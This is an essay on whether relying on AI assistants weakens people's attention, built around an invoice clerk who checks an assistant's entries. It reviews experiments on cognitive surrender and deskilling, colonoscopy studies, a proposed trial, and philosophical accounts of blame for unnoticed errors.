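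People who worry about delegated work aren't necessarily good at overseeing it, because they can worry about an outcome without looking at the evidence. At nine in the evening, the invoice worker lies on the sofa wondering whether the assistant paid the right account. The only way to find out is to compare the invoice with the supplier's bank details, which are both in the office system. Worry helps if it makes the worker compare them the next morning, but it does little if the worker just asks the assistant whether it is sure.

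Worry can also interfere with reading. A worker who thinks about yesterday's payments while checking today's invoices is mind wandering, which is associated with lower accuracy in laboratory tasks. Suppose that, when calm, the worker catches 90% of wrong invoices and queries 5% of correct ones. On a worried day, sensitivity falls from 2.93 to 1.5 because the worker is distracted, and the criterion falls from 0.18 to −0.25 because the worker is more suspicious. The worker now catches only 84% of wrong invoices and queries 31% of correct ones, about 61 a week instead of 10, which colleagues would probably take as a sign of unusual care.

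Poor checking can cause worry, too. Suppose the worker approved Thursday's 40 invoices unread. With an error rate of 1%, there is a 33% chance that at least one was wrong, so the worker has good reason to worry. Spending two hours checking the invoices against the purchase orders first, and catching 80% of the errors, would have cut that chance to about 8%. Zhang and colleagues did not ask how thoroughly people had checked their work, so their most vigilant respondents may include both people who still worried after checking everything and people who worried because they had not checked at all.

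## Whether reliance weakens the ability to attend or only its use

A worker who approves invoices without reading them may have lost some of the ability to concentrate, as Mitchell and colleagues fear, or may not be using it.

People who worry about this tend to run three claims together. One is that people attend less while they are using an assistant. Another is that they go on attending less for a while after someone takes it away. The most serious is that their ability to attend declines lastingly. Suppose the invoice worker caught 80% of wrong invoices before the firm bought the assistant. With made-up figures, the claims predict these catch rates:

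| What has happened to the worker | Before the assistant | While using it | First week without it | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attends less during use only | 80% | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Also attends less for a while afterwards | 80% | 60% | 65% | 80% |
| Has lost some of the ability | 80% | 60% | 65% | 65% |

Workers who have lost some of their ability to attend and workers who have only stopped using it perform the same while they have the assistant, so studies of people using AI can't show that it has weakened their ability to attend. To find an after-effect, researchers have to test people without the assistant. To find a lasting loss, they have to test them again weeks or months later and compare them with similar people who never had the assistant, because the share of errors people catch also changes when the workload grows or a supplier redesigns its invoices.

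### While the assistant is at hand

There is good evidence that people scrutinise less while using AI. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which sometimes gave wrong answers. Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, in place of both intuition and deliberate thought. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, people without the chatbot got about 46% of the puzzles right. People with it got 71% right when its answer was correct and about 31% when it was wrong. In the first experiment, those who opened the chat followed its correct advice more than 90% of the time and its wrong advice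 about 80% of the time.

An invoice worker who rejected only one wrong entry in five would leave the firm $240 a week worse off than if nobody checked. But accepting a chatbot's answers unchecked can be a reasonable policy for someone who isn't employed to check them. At these accuracy rates, access to the chatbot would lower the average score only if it were wrong on more than about 62% of the puzzles.

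PsyPost's *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading* reports that many participants still accepted faulty answers when the researchers offered a bonus for correct ones. These participants may have been able to scrutinise the answers but seen no reason to think harder for a bonus, because they already believed the chatbot was right. People who were good at solving unfamiliar problems, or who enjoyed effortful thinking, were less likely to accept faulty answers.

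As *PAUSE* (2026) summarises their 2025 preprint, Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab used electroencephalography (EEG) to record the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. Those using ChatGPT had the weakest connectivity, or coordination between brain regions, across networks involved in memory, attention and mental control. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and recalled them poorly. Some of this lingered when they later wrote unaided, and the researchers called the reduced engagement "cognitive debt".

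Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, raise five concerns about the study: its small sample, whether others could reproduce the analyses, how the researchers handled the EEG data, inconsistencies in the reported results, and limited transparency about procedures. Even if every measurement is sound, weaker connectivity while ChatGPT does some of the writing is about what one would expect, since the person is doing less, and it doesn't show that the brain has become less capable. The lingering effect would matter more, but the small sample weakens that finding most, and people who had written their earlier essays unaided had practised the task more.

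Georgiou (2025), in *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers*, randomly assigned students to write an argumentative text with or without ChatGPT. Students then filled in a questionnaire on mental effort, attention, deep processing and strategic thinking, and the ChatGPT group scored lower. The questionnaire recorded how attentive students thought they had been rather than testing their attention, and it again concerned the period of use.

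### After ten minutes of help

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested people just after they lost access to AI help. In their first experiment, 354 Americans recruited online worked through 15 fraction problems, and 191 of them, chosen at random, had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer by typing "answer?" Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers. On the last three problems, those who had used the AI solved 57% and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

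Much of that gap could be an artefact, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, to remove people who couldn't do fractions. This removed 26% of the group without AI but only 3% of the AI group, where weak participants could get answers from the chatbot. If the two groups were equally able at the start, about a quarter of the remaining AI group would have been excluded had they worked without AI. If those people solved 10% of the last three problems and everyone else did as well as the group without AI, the AI group would average 59%, close to the 57% observed, even if the AI had no effect.

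The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this by testing everyone on three easy problems beforehand and excluding people based on the results. The group without AI also had a sidebar, which showed worked solutions they had already seen and disappeared at the same point as the AI. This time the AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the others 77%, a difference that chance would produce about one time in fifty. The AI group skipped 10% and the others 7%, a difference that could easily be chance.

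A third experiment gave 201 people reading comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance test. One group had an AI assistant for the first five questions and then lost it. That group answered 76% of the last three questions correctly, compared with 89% in the other group, and skipped 8%, compared with 1%. Liu and colleagues counted an answer given in under five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the passage in that time.

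The damage in the second experiment seemed to fall on people who used the AI in a particular way:

| Group in the second experiment | Share of the AI group | Solved without AI | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly asked for answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Said they did not use the AI | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Never had the AI | n/a | 77% | 7% |

These results don't establish that asking for hints protects people. People who had the AI and ignored it solved 89%, twelve points more than people who never had it. The two groups had done almost the same thing, so the AI can't have caused that difference, and the people who ignored it were presumably better at fractions. The pretest had shown no significant difference between the groups, but it had only three easy problems, so it measured skill imprecisely. Differences that existed before the study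 must also explain some of the shortfall among those who asked for answers, and Liu and colleagues warn that this comparison isn't necessarily causal.

The randomised comparisons support a short-lived after-effect, probably a modest one. Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. After seeing problems solved in seconds, people may feel that unaided work takes unreasonably long. And people who haven't struggled with problems don't find out what they can do. The lower scores could also be explained by the comparison group having just had more practice, but that wouldn't obviously make people skip more. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately, so they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

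Persistence differs from sustained attention, though. It is the willingness to keep working on something that has turned out to be hard. Someone who skips a fraction problem has usually noticed that it is hard and decided to stop, and the record shows the skip. When a worker's attention lapses on invoice 160, the worker hasn't decided anything, and the record shows an ordinary approval. The worker could persist, reading until six o'clock without a break, and still miss errors from boredom. The equivalent of skipping a problem would be sending an invoice back because working out the freight charge is too much trouble. Solving three problems also takes too little time for a vigilance decrement to appear.

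The two may still be related. If attention drifts because people weigh the task against other things they could be doing, anything that makes unaided work feel more tedious should make their attention drift sooner. The skipping result is a reason to test this prediction but does not confirm it.

The longer studies were done in schools and are about learning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without unrestricted access to GPT-4. Those with access did 48% better during practice and 17% worse on a later exam taken without GPT-4. These students may never have acquired the skill they were practising, whereas an experienced invoice clerk already has the skills the job needs and could only lose them.

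### Doctors who found fewer growths

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of worse unaided performance after exposure to AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) followed 19 doctors at four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the lining of the bowel through a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. This is much more like checking invoices than solving fraction problems is, because the doctor has to spot something that may not be there. But adenomas turn up in about a quarter of patients, while only one invoice in a hundred is wrong.

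Towards the end of 2021 the clinics introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and from then on the date of the examination determined whether it was on or off. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the change and the three months after it, leaving out the first 100 at each clinic while the doctors got used to the system. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the change and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it. The six-point fall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and only four of them improved.

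The simplest of several competing explanations is that doctors who get used to having help look less carefully without it. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected computer support.

The total number of examinations at the clinics rose from 795 to 1,382 after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed them to take more patients from their waiting lists. The increase could have tired the doctors, and could also have changed the mix of patients in ways that age and sex don't capture. The two clinics with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls, as would be expected if an unusually good spell had ended. The doctors also knew when the AI was off, and nobody recorded how long they spent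 inspecting each patient, so the data can't show whether they looked for less time or less attentively.

The AI-assisted examinations add to the doubt. In those same months the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of AI-assisted patients, a smaller share than they had found without AI before the change. In randomised trials the software raised detection by about eight points on average. Some other studies find no benefit in ordinary practice, but even useless software shouldn't push detection below where it started. Either the doctors had become worse at looking even with the AI on, or something else lowered detection in all patients during those months. From the workload figures, I think the second explanation accounts for at least part of the fall.

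The doctors' short exposure to AI is another reason for caution. The 19 doctors did 734 AI-assisted examinations in the period analysed, about 39 each. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, doubts that doctors with about 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. Bainbridge's point that skill fades without use doesn't fit well either, since these doctors still examined about half their patients unaided.

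A Norwegian trial tested how doctors perform after they stop using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, before, during and after the use of AI. The outcome was the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
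|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group performed significantly better or worse afterwards than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' decline may have been temporary, because they were still using AI on other days. If so, the decline would be an after-effect of using AI, or a habit that lasts only while doctors have the assistant.

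The trial provides evidence against a large permanent loss but little evidence about a small one. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a detection rate as low as about 23% after AI, which would be a fall nearly as big as the Polish one. There was no group of doctors who never had AI, so ordinary improvement with experience could have hidden some loss, especially among the inexperienced. The two studies also counted different things. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas per patient hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the doctors may have been missing mostly smaller or less advanced growths. The Norwegian count left out polyps under 5 millimetres, so it would not have shown a decline confined to those.

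### Surveys and impressions

Baldeo's 2026 study of 1,923 working adults is much larger but provides much weaker evidence. According to AfroTech's *Study finds more reliance on GenAI is linked to lower confidence*, the study recruited participants through professional networks, online forums, LinkedIn and direct invitations, so they already used AI at work and had agreed to answer questions about it. The paper's title refers to the weakening of "executive function", the mental control that keeps someone on a task, but the study is correlational. People who doubt their own reasoning have more reason to rely on an assistant, which would produce the same link between reliance and low confidence without any weakening.

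In a press release, ID Quotient Advisory Group (2026), a firm promoting the paper, gives the study a more optimistic reading. It says that AI may help most when people use it as a "thought partner", and that its effect depends on whether they stay "mentally present". That may well be true, but a correlation in a self-selected sample is no better evidence for this reading than for the pessimistic one.

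Reports of shrinking attention spans are even weaker evidence. Psychiatric Times' *Are Chatbots Dumbing Us Down?* mentions reports from several countries that heavy reliance on digital tools "may correlate" with declining sustained attention among the young, but these cover digital tools in general. When people say they can't concentrate as they used to, their experience is worth taking seriously, but the cause could be more interruptions, worse sleep or a duller job. People also judge their own attention badly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants were confident about most of the defects they had missed.

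### Attention that has gone elsewhere

Some researchers think that what others call erosion is a change in the work people do rather than a loss of ability. In a letter that responds to the Polish study and shares its title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias from what they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and attend to other parts. A doctor whose software looks for polyps might take more care to expose every fold of the bowel and to judge which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

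The invoice worker could reallocate in the same way. A clerk who stops typing may spend the time settling disputes with suppliers, getting better at that and slower at spotting two swapped digits. A test on swapped digits would record only the loss. However, the Polish study doesn't establish that reallocation is already happening, though the letter claims it does. Budzyń and colleagues didn't measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else, and detection with the AI on was no better than before it arrived. In their reply, they describe their study as meant to generate hypotheses, which seems the right weight to give it on either side.

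Some evidence also suggests that people can learn from an assistant. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with AI detection scored better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so this result is suggestive at most. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline after the software was introduced.

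These results conflict less with the mathematics classroom findings than they seem to. Polyp software marks a place on the screen, and the doctor still has to look there and decide. A chatbot that supplies the answer to a fraction problem leaves the student nothing to do. Bastani and colleagues also tested a version of their tutor that guided students without simply giving answers, and Liu and colleagues note that this removed part of the harm. If what matters is whether the person still has work to do, the invoice worker's risk depends on how the assistant is set up. An assistant that enters the invoices and highlights the two fields with the lowest confidence keeps the worker looking at invoices, while one that reports a finished batch does not.

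### A trial that could settle it

None of these studies tested sustained attention itself before and after months of using an assistant, though such a trial would not be unusual. *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) identifies a particular lack of long-term studies of adults and professionals.

A large employer about to introduce an invoice assistant could give it to a randomly chosen half of its clerks now and to the rest eight months later. Beforehand, all the clerks would take a continuous performance test, in which they watch a long stream of letters or digits and respond only to certain ones. The test should last at least half an hour and include enough non-targets to produce some false alarms, so that researchers can distinguish a loss of sensitivity from a stricter criterion for responding. The clerks would also check a batch of invoices with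 planted errors, some obvious enough that missing them would reveal a lapse of attention.

After six months the first group would give up the assistant. Both groups would repeat the tests that week and again two months later. The attention test measures a general ability and the planted errors measure a learned skill, and one could decline without the other. Each time, the clerks would take the attention test once for ordinary pay and once with a substantial bonus for accuracy, in random order. If the bonus closed the gap between the groups, the first group would still have the ability but would have stopped using it. If the gap remained despite the bonus, both that week and two months later, that would be the first good evidence of a lasting loss.

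The number of clerks needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *δ* standard deviations, is roughly

*n* = 15.7 × (1 − *r*²) / *δ*²

where *r* is the correlation between a clerk's scores before and after. The second fraction experiment found a difference in problems solved of about 0.2 standard deviations. With *δ* at 0.2 and *r* at 0.7, each group needs 200 clerks. But some clerks in the comparison group will use a chatbot on their own initiative. If 30% of them do, and it affects them just as much, the measurable difference shrinks to 0.14 and each group needs about 400. Every further rise in private use makes the trial more expensive, and at some point an employer would no longer be able to find a comparison group.

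## Responsibility for what a person fails to notice

Whether the invoice worker has lost some of the ability to attend or has only stopped using it, wrong payments will sometimes go out, and somebody will ask whether the worker is to blame. The answer may depend on how the mistake happened. Here are three possibilities:

- The worker reads carefully and takes breaks, but their mind wanders for a moment during the 150th invoice of the week and they approve a wrong amount.
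- The worker means to open Wednesday's batch after lunch, gets absorbed in a dispute with a supplier and never thinks of the batch again. The payments go out at five o'clock, one of them wrong.
- The worker knows from experience that they take in very little after an hour of reading. They read for two hours without a break and approve a wrong amount in the second hour.

In all three cases the worker fails to do something without being aware of failing, which philosophers call an unwitting omission. Most of us would blame the worker for at least one of them. That is puzzling, because three plausible claims conflict:

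1. People are to blame only for what they control.
2. People don't control a failure while they are unaware of it.
3. People are sometimes to blame for failures they were unaware of.

In *Responsibility and Vigilance*, Murray discusses a case from the philosopher Randolph Clarke that resembles the forgotten batch. A man whom Murray calls Joel promises his wife to buy milk on the way home, starts thinking about a paper he is writing, and passes the shop without stopping. He never decided to skip the milk, so there is no bad decision to blame him for. Murray thinks it isn't enough for his wife to say that he should have known better, because that explains one failure by pointing to another and doesn't show what connects either to Joel.

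### Denying that people are to blame

Sceptics reject the third claim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits their argument to Michael Zimmerman, Gideon Rosen and Neil Levy. They argue that people who do wrong while consciously thinking it is wrong are plainly to blame, but people who do wrong without realising it are to blame only if they are to blame for not realising it. For example, a pilot who starts to take off without releasing the gust lock (a device that holds a parked aircraft's controls still) is to blame only if the pilot is to blame for not knowing it was on.

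Nobody can choose what to believe, so blame for ignorance has to come from an earlier act that caused it, such as a pilot's skipping a checklist. But the pilot may not have realised that skipping the checklist was wrong either, in which case we have to look for a still earlier act. The pilot is to blame only if the pilot knew that one of these acts was wrong when doing it. Zimmerman and Levy think such acts are rare. Rosen thinks we can seldom tell when one has occurred, because people who act against their own judgment look much like people who have talked themselves out of that judgment.

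A sceptic would not blame the worker for the 150th invoice or the forgotten batch. For the two-hour session, the sceptic would blame a worker who thought "I'm not taking this in, I ought to stop" and carried on, but not one who thought "I'm fine, only twenty more".

One objection is that people can know something without thinking of it at the time. The encyclopedia gives the philosopher Haji's example of Tara, who believes it is wrong to get drunk but doesn't consciously think of this as she drinks a third gin and tonic. Haji thinks she may still be to blame. Levy could reply that we can reasonably expect people to do only what they could do by explicit reasoning, and that nobody can reason from a thought that isn't in their mind. That reply seems too strong for the invoice office, where much of a clerk's skill is having the right thought come to mind unprompted, and the firm pays for that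 skill.

Sceptics also face the awkward result that workers who never ask themselves whether they are still reading are less open to blame than those who do. They can accept this, because knowingly carrying on after one has stopped reading is worse. A firm can also retrain oblivious workers, or give them different work, without blaming them. But sceptics must give up resentment, guilt and the idea that the worker deserved a reprimand, and many people will be unwilling to do that over a forgotten batch.

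Other philosophers give up the first claim. On Angela Smith's view, for example, forgetting the batch would be blameworthy because it shows that the worker doesn't care enough about the suppliers or the firm. Murray objects that Joel cares about his wife and his promise and simply makes a mistake. A single lapse is also poor evidence about how much someone cares. Suppose that nine workers in ten are careful and catch 90% of wrong invoices, while the tenth is careless and catches 60%. If they all see the same number of wrong invoices, the careful workers account for 69% of the misses. A manager who treats every miss as a sign of indifference would therefore usually be mistaken.

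### Having been able to notice

Many philosophers reject the second claim instead. They think that someone who can notice an error controls whether they miss it, even if they don't use the ability at the time. Hart held an early version of this view, that responsibility for negligence rests on a person's capacity to do what the law requires. In Clarke's version, as Murray presents it, a person is blameworthy if they have the general capacities of a responsible adult, are free in failing to act, and are less aware of the obligation and the failure than a standard suited to their own abilities requires. By "free" Murray means roughly that nobody has taken over the person's decisions.

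The worker who forgot the batch meets these conditions. They remember batches on other days, nothing prevented them from remembering this one, and a competent clerk would have remembered. So the worker is to blame, even though they never chose to leave the batch unopened.

This approach also explains why we excuse some failures. Murray and Vargas describe Faye, who is broke and walks past a shop where she would have won a cash prize as the millionth customer. She could easily have gone in, but nothing she knew or could see gave her a reason to, so nobody can fault her for missing the prize. The invoice worker is in Faye's position if the assistant sends a payment to a supplier's old bank account and nobody has told the worker about the new one.

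The best objection is that a general ability doesn't guarantee success on each occasion. The worker has caught hundreds of wrong amounts, so they usually notice them, but they may not have been able to notice this one while their mind was wandering. Murray and Vargas reply that what we mean by an ability depends on why we are asking. Engineers who ask whether a dam can hold back a flood want a prediction. But an editor who asks whether an author can meet a deadline is partly asking what they may demand of the author, so the answer may be yes even if everyone expects the author to be late.

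That reply works well for the author, who can decide to start writing, but less well for the worker reading the 150th invoice, who had already decided to read carefully and was doing so. The worker did not choose to let their mind wander, and had nothing further to decide until the thought had passed. This suggests a more lenient position on slips, meaning lapses by competent people who care about the task and have taken reasonable steps to do it well. On this position, blaming people for slips is unfair because nobody can reasonably expect them to avoid every one.

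Whether a capacity theorist has to disagree depends on whether the standard of awareness applies to each moment or to how someone does the job over a period. On the first reading, the worker fell below the standard on the 150th invoice. On the second, a careful clerk who catches 90 of the year's 100 wrong invoices has met it, despite missing ten. The second reading seems better for work that consists of thousands of similar judgments, because under the first, even the best clerk would be at fault about ten times a year. The second reading would not excuse the forgotten batch, since opening a batch is a single daily task that a competent person can reliably remember.

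### Vigilance as a form of control

Murray tries to define the ability involved more exactly as vigilance, in the philosophers' sense of a capacity to bring relevant considerations to mind when they matter. He holds that people have a duty to maintain a certain level of vigilance, measured by the effort they put into staying aware of their surroundings. Driving through a crowded city at night calls for much more effort than driving on a straight, empty highway in Wyoming. Joel is to blame because he put in less effort than the situation called for.

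According to Murray, we accept a demand for attention because we have made promises, formed relationships or taken on projects that we can't honour without paying attention, and never for its own sake. The demand weakens when circumstances make it harder to pay attention. If Joel had just learned that his father had died, we would excuse him for forgetting the milk, because the news would have overwhelmed his ability to think of anything else. Thinking about a paper doesn't have that effect, so we don't accept it as an excuse.

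Murray uses a neuroscience theory, the expected value of control, to show that people have this ability. According to the theory, concentrating takes effort, and the brain allocates concentration by weighing the likely benefit against that effort. We can therefore influence what we will remember. Someone who treats a promise as important puts more effort into storing it in memory and is more likely to recall it at the right moment. The theory resembles the opportunity-cost account of why attention fades during monitoring.

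If attention fades because other work seems more worthwhile, a worker might have stayed alert by taking the invoices more seriously, and Murray can say that they should have. But if it fades because a limited capacity runs out, a worker three hours into a session is more like the bereaved Joel. The psychological evidence doesn't support either explanation alone, so workers are probably open to this kind of blame for only part of the decline.

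Murray and Vargas argue that people accept such demanding standards because they want to be reliable at the things they value, and want others to see them that way. A clerk who says "That was my mistake, I should have caught it" is also telling the firm that they normally catch such errors, while refusing the blame would suggest that they can't be relied on. An isolated mistake doesn't threaten an established reputation (nobody doubts that LeBron James can play basketball after one bad pass), but repeated or very serious mistakes do.

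Murray and Vargas also describe two kinds of unreasonable demand. People can object if others put them in a role for which they are unsuited, as when friends expect someone with no sense of direction to lead them through a foreign city. They can also object if something in the situation systematically defeats an ability they have. Spending ten hours a week looking for errors that turn up once every five hours seems to be a demand of the second kind. Murray and Vargas say that when someone makes a mistake under a reasonable demand, the community must either blame the person or lower its expectations. If a worker reads carefully and still keeps missing wrong invoices, the firm has a reason to lower its expectations.

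Murray says that whether someone counts as overwhelmed depends partly on what their community expects of people in a similar position. This is a problem because a community can expect too little or too much. If everyone in an office clicks "approve" without reading, the expectation may fall until nobody there is at fault. In another office, managers who have never checked invoices may expect more than anyone can do. People need to be able to criticise the expectations themselves, and Murray deliberately leaves open how to set the right level.

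The other difficulty is that people can have good reason to accept blame they don't deserve. A clerk who wants to keep the job has good reason to apologise even for errors that nobody would have caught. Murray and Vargas call their project mainly descriptive, and it explains why conscientious people blame themselves for slips without showing that they are right to do so.

### Executive processes in the brain

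In *Neuroscience and Normativity* (2021), Hirstein defends an account he developed with Katrina Sifferd and Tyler Fagan in *Responsible Brains*. They ground responsibility in the brain's executive processes, which include planning, switching between tasks, holding back impulses, and monitoring what one is doing. On their account, a person with a minimal working set of these processes is negligent if the processes should have been active but were not.

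Hirstein discusses Sam and Ruth, parents who get distracted while hosting a dinner party and forget their child in the bath, who drowns. He describes their fault as a failure of monitoring. They needed to sustain their attention only for as long as the bath took to fill, and they could have used a timer. How serious the negligence is depends on four things:

- how often the person has failed in this way before
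- how obvious it was that the situation called for attention
- how likely attention was to prevent the harm
- how bad the consequences were

The second point makes the worker more to blame for the forgotten batch than for the 150th invoice, because the worker knew that the batch needed opening, while nothing set the 150th invoice apart from the others. The first point counts against the worker in the two-hour session if they have missed errors late in a session before. The fourth point is harder to accept. If two workers' minds wander for ten seconds, one over a $400 invoice and the other over a $60,000 one, they have done the same thing, unless the second could see the amount and should have been more careful because of it. People do judge the second more harshly, but they may be reacting more to the size of the loss than to anything the worker did.

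The legal philosopher Douglas Husak objects that neuroscience has no consequences for our judgments of responsibility. Hirstein replies that it can show when someone lacks an ability. A scan taken just after a stroke might show that the patient can no longer hold back harmful impulses, before the patient has done anything. That is a fair point about strokes, but the worker who forgot the batch has a healthy brain, and the dispute is about whether its executive processes should have been active that afternoon. A scan can't settle that, because it depends on what the firm could reasonably ask of the worker.

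Michael Moore raises a related objection, citing an experiment in which a region at the front of the brain became active when people successfully resisted cake. He asks whether someone who eats the cake while the region stays inactive is responsible. Hirstein answers yes, because the region should have become active and what this network does is, in effect, what the person does. But the inactivity may just be how giving in to cake appears on a scan, in which case it doesn't settle whether the person could have resisted. The account may still help identify which kind of attention was missing, as the timer in the bath example shows.

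### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

Tracing still ties blame to control, but the control can come earlier. In *The Place of the Trace*, Murray gives the standard example of Pete, who crashes because he is too drunk to control his car. Pete is to blame for the crash because he is to blame for drinking so much while he still had control over himself.

Murray's harder case is a ship's captain who slips into a daydream on a familiar route and hits submerged rocks. She never chose to daydream or to do anything that made a crash likely, so there seems to be no earlier decision to blame her for. For the same reason, he argued in his earlier paper that tracing doesn't explain why Joel is to blame for forgetting the milk.

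The philosopher Matt King argues that tracing is unnecessary even for Pete. If Pete knew the risk when he drank, he was reckless, and we can blame him for that directly. If he didn't think of the risk, he was negligent, and tracing the crash to his drinking still leaves us to explain why he is to blame for negligent drinking. King thinks that if we could explain that without tracing, the same explanation would cover the crash.

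Murray replies that Pete's situation changed during the evening. At the bar he was able to think about the drive home but didn't, and that unused ability explains why he was at fault. At the wheel he no longer had the ability, so that explanation doesn't apply to the crash, and we need tracing to connect the crash to his earlier fault. The captain may also have been at fault earlier, if she was so sure of the route that she decided, without much thought, that it needed little attention.

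The captain's overconfidence resembles automation complacency, and the reply needs the same qualification. Giving a task little attention is a fault only if the error rate and the stakes warrant more. If the route was so safe that no sensible captain would have watched it closely, the earlier choice was a good one and gives no reason to blame the captain for what went unnoticed later. The same goes for a worker who sensibly leaves the small invoices unread.

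Tracing handles the two-hour session best. By the second hour the worker may no longer be able to read properly, but at the end of the first hour they could still have decided to take a break. Suppose they catch 90% of wrong invoices in the first hour and 40% in the second, and that a fifteen-minute break would keep them at 90%. They read 20 invoices in the second hour, of which 0.2 are wrong on average. The break would prevent 0.1 misses, worth $40, at a cost of $10 in working time. The worker should therefore have taken it, and is to blame for the wrong payment because they didn't. The careful worker who missed the 150th invoice made no such earlier decision.

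Murray also explains why people with many commitments can't avoid this kind of risk. He calls human agency "scattered", meaning that we start something, leave it and come back to it later, because we have more goals than we can attend to at once. Working this way lets the worker settle a dispute with a supplier while a batch waits, but it also makes it possible to forget the batch. Each additional agent that the worker supervises adds another unfinished task to return to.

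### What delegation changes

When a worker enters invoices by hand, the error that causes a wrong payment and the failure to notice it happen together. Delegating the work to an AI assistant adds an earlier, deliberate decision. Every later miss can seem to trace back to that decision, because the worker or the firm knew that the assistant would make mistakes and that people are poor at catching them.

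Foreseeing the misses isn't enough for blame, however. Suppose a clerk can enter an invoice by hand without errors in six minutes, or check the assistant's entry in three. Delegating saves ten hours a week, or $20,000 over a 50-week year. A clerk who catches 90% of the year's 100 wrong invoices misses ten, which costs $4,000. Delegating was reasonable even though everyone could foresee about ten wrong payments a year, so the decision to delegate doesn't make the clerk blameworthy for them. The firm may still owe an explanation and a refund to the suppliers who lost money, which fits the strict answerability that Baum and colleagues defend.

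The decision to delegate could also be a bad one. The firm might have expected the worker to check 200 invoices a week on top of a full-time job, leaving no time to read them. The blame then traces back to the manager who set the workload. The worker might have foreseen the problem too, but would be at fault only if they could have refused the work or warned someone. In most offices the person who does the checking did not choose the assistant, the volume or the deadlines, so tracing blame back to the decision to delegate will often lead to someone other than the person who missed the error.

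Delegation might also weaken the ability to notice errors, although there is still little evidence of a lasting loss. On accounts that base blame on ability, a worker who has lost the skill isn't to blame for failing to use it. They can still be blamed for letting the skill lapse, but only if they could have foreseen the loss and prevented it with reasonable effort, for instance by entering a few invoices by hand each week. A worker who still has the skill but is out of the habit of using it has no such excuse. A new employee who has only ever delegated the work never developed the skill, so they aren't to blame either, and the firm shouldn't have given them the checking without training.

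People who can predict that their attention will fail have a stronger duty to take precautions, even if they can't stop the failure when it happens. Hirstein discusses Kenneth Parks, who killed while asleep, and thinks Parks had a disorder in which people act out their dreams. He argues that Parks was not responsible, because the executive processes are inactive during such sleep. But he adds that someone who has already harmed people in this condition may be negligent if they take no steps to prevent it happening again. The later episode would be just as involuntary, but the person had a warning while awake.

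The worker who knows that they stop taking things in after an hour has also had a warning. They can't predict which invoice they will miss, but it is enough to know that the second hour goes badly and that a break takes little time. The duty to prepare is also much easier to meet than the duty to stay alert, because a worker who is fresh at nine in the morning can set a timer for ten o'clock in a few seconds. Murray and Vargas similarly count writing a note or setting a reminder as part of managing information properly.

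People can also forget to set the timer, and the sceptics might then have to look for an earlier fault again. Forgetting once is a small slip. But a worker who has known about the problem for months and never set a timer has had dozens of chances to do so, and even a sceptic will probably find that the worker thought of it at least once and didn't bother.

A more serious limitation is that few workers know how their attention fails. A worker who is as overconfident as the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* may never get any warning that their attention is failing. The firm is often in a better position, because it can plant errors and compare catch rates by time of day. Once the firm can predict when workers will miss errors, the duty to act falls mainly on it. A worker who tells the manager "I can't read these properly after an hour" and is told to carry on has done most of what the duty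 requires.

### What judgments about blame can settle

Philosophers on all sides appeal to what people would ordinarily say about Joel or the drunk driver, so it makes sense to ask people. Murray predicted that if vigilance is the basis of blame, people will excuse a lapse more readily when the situation puts more strain on attention. He said nobody had tested this yet. He expected the prediction to hold overall, with exceptions where people excuse someone under mild strain or blame someone under severe strain.

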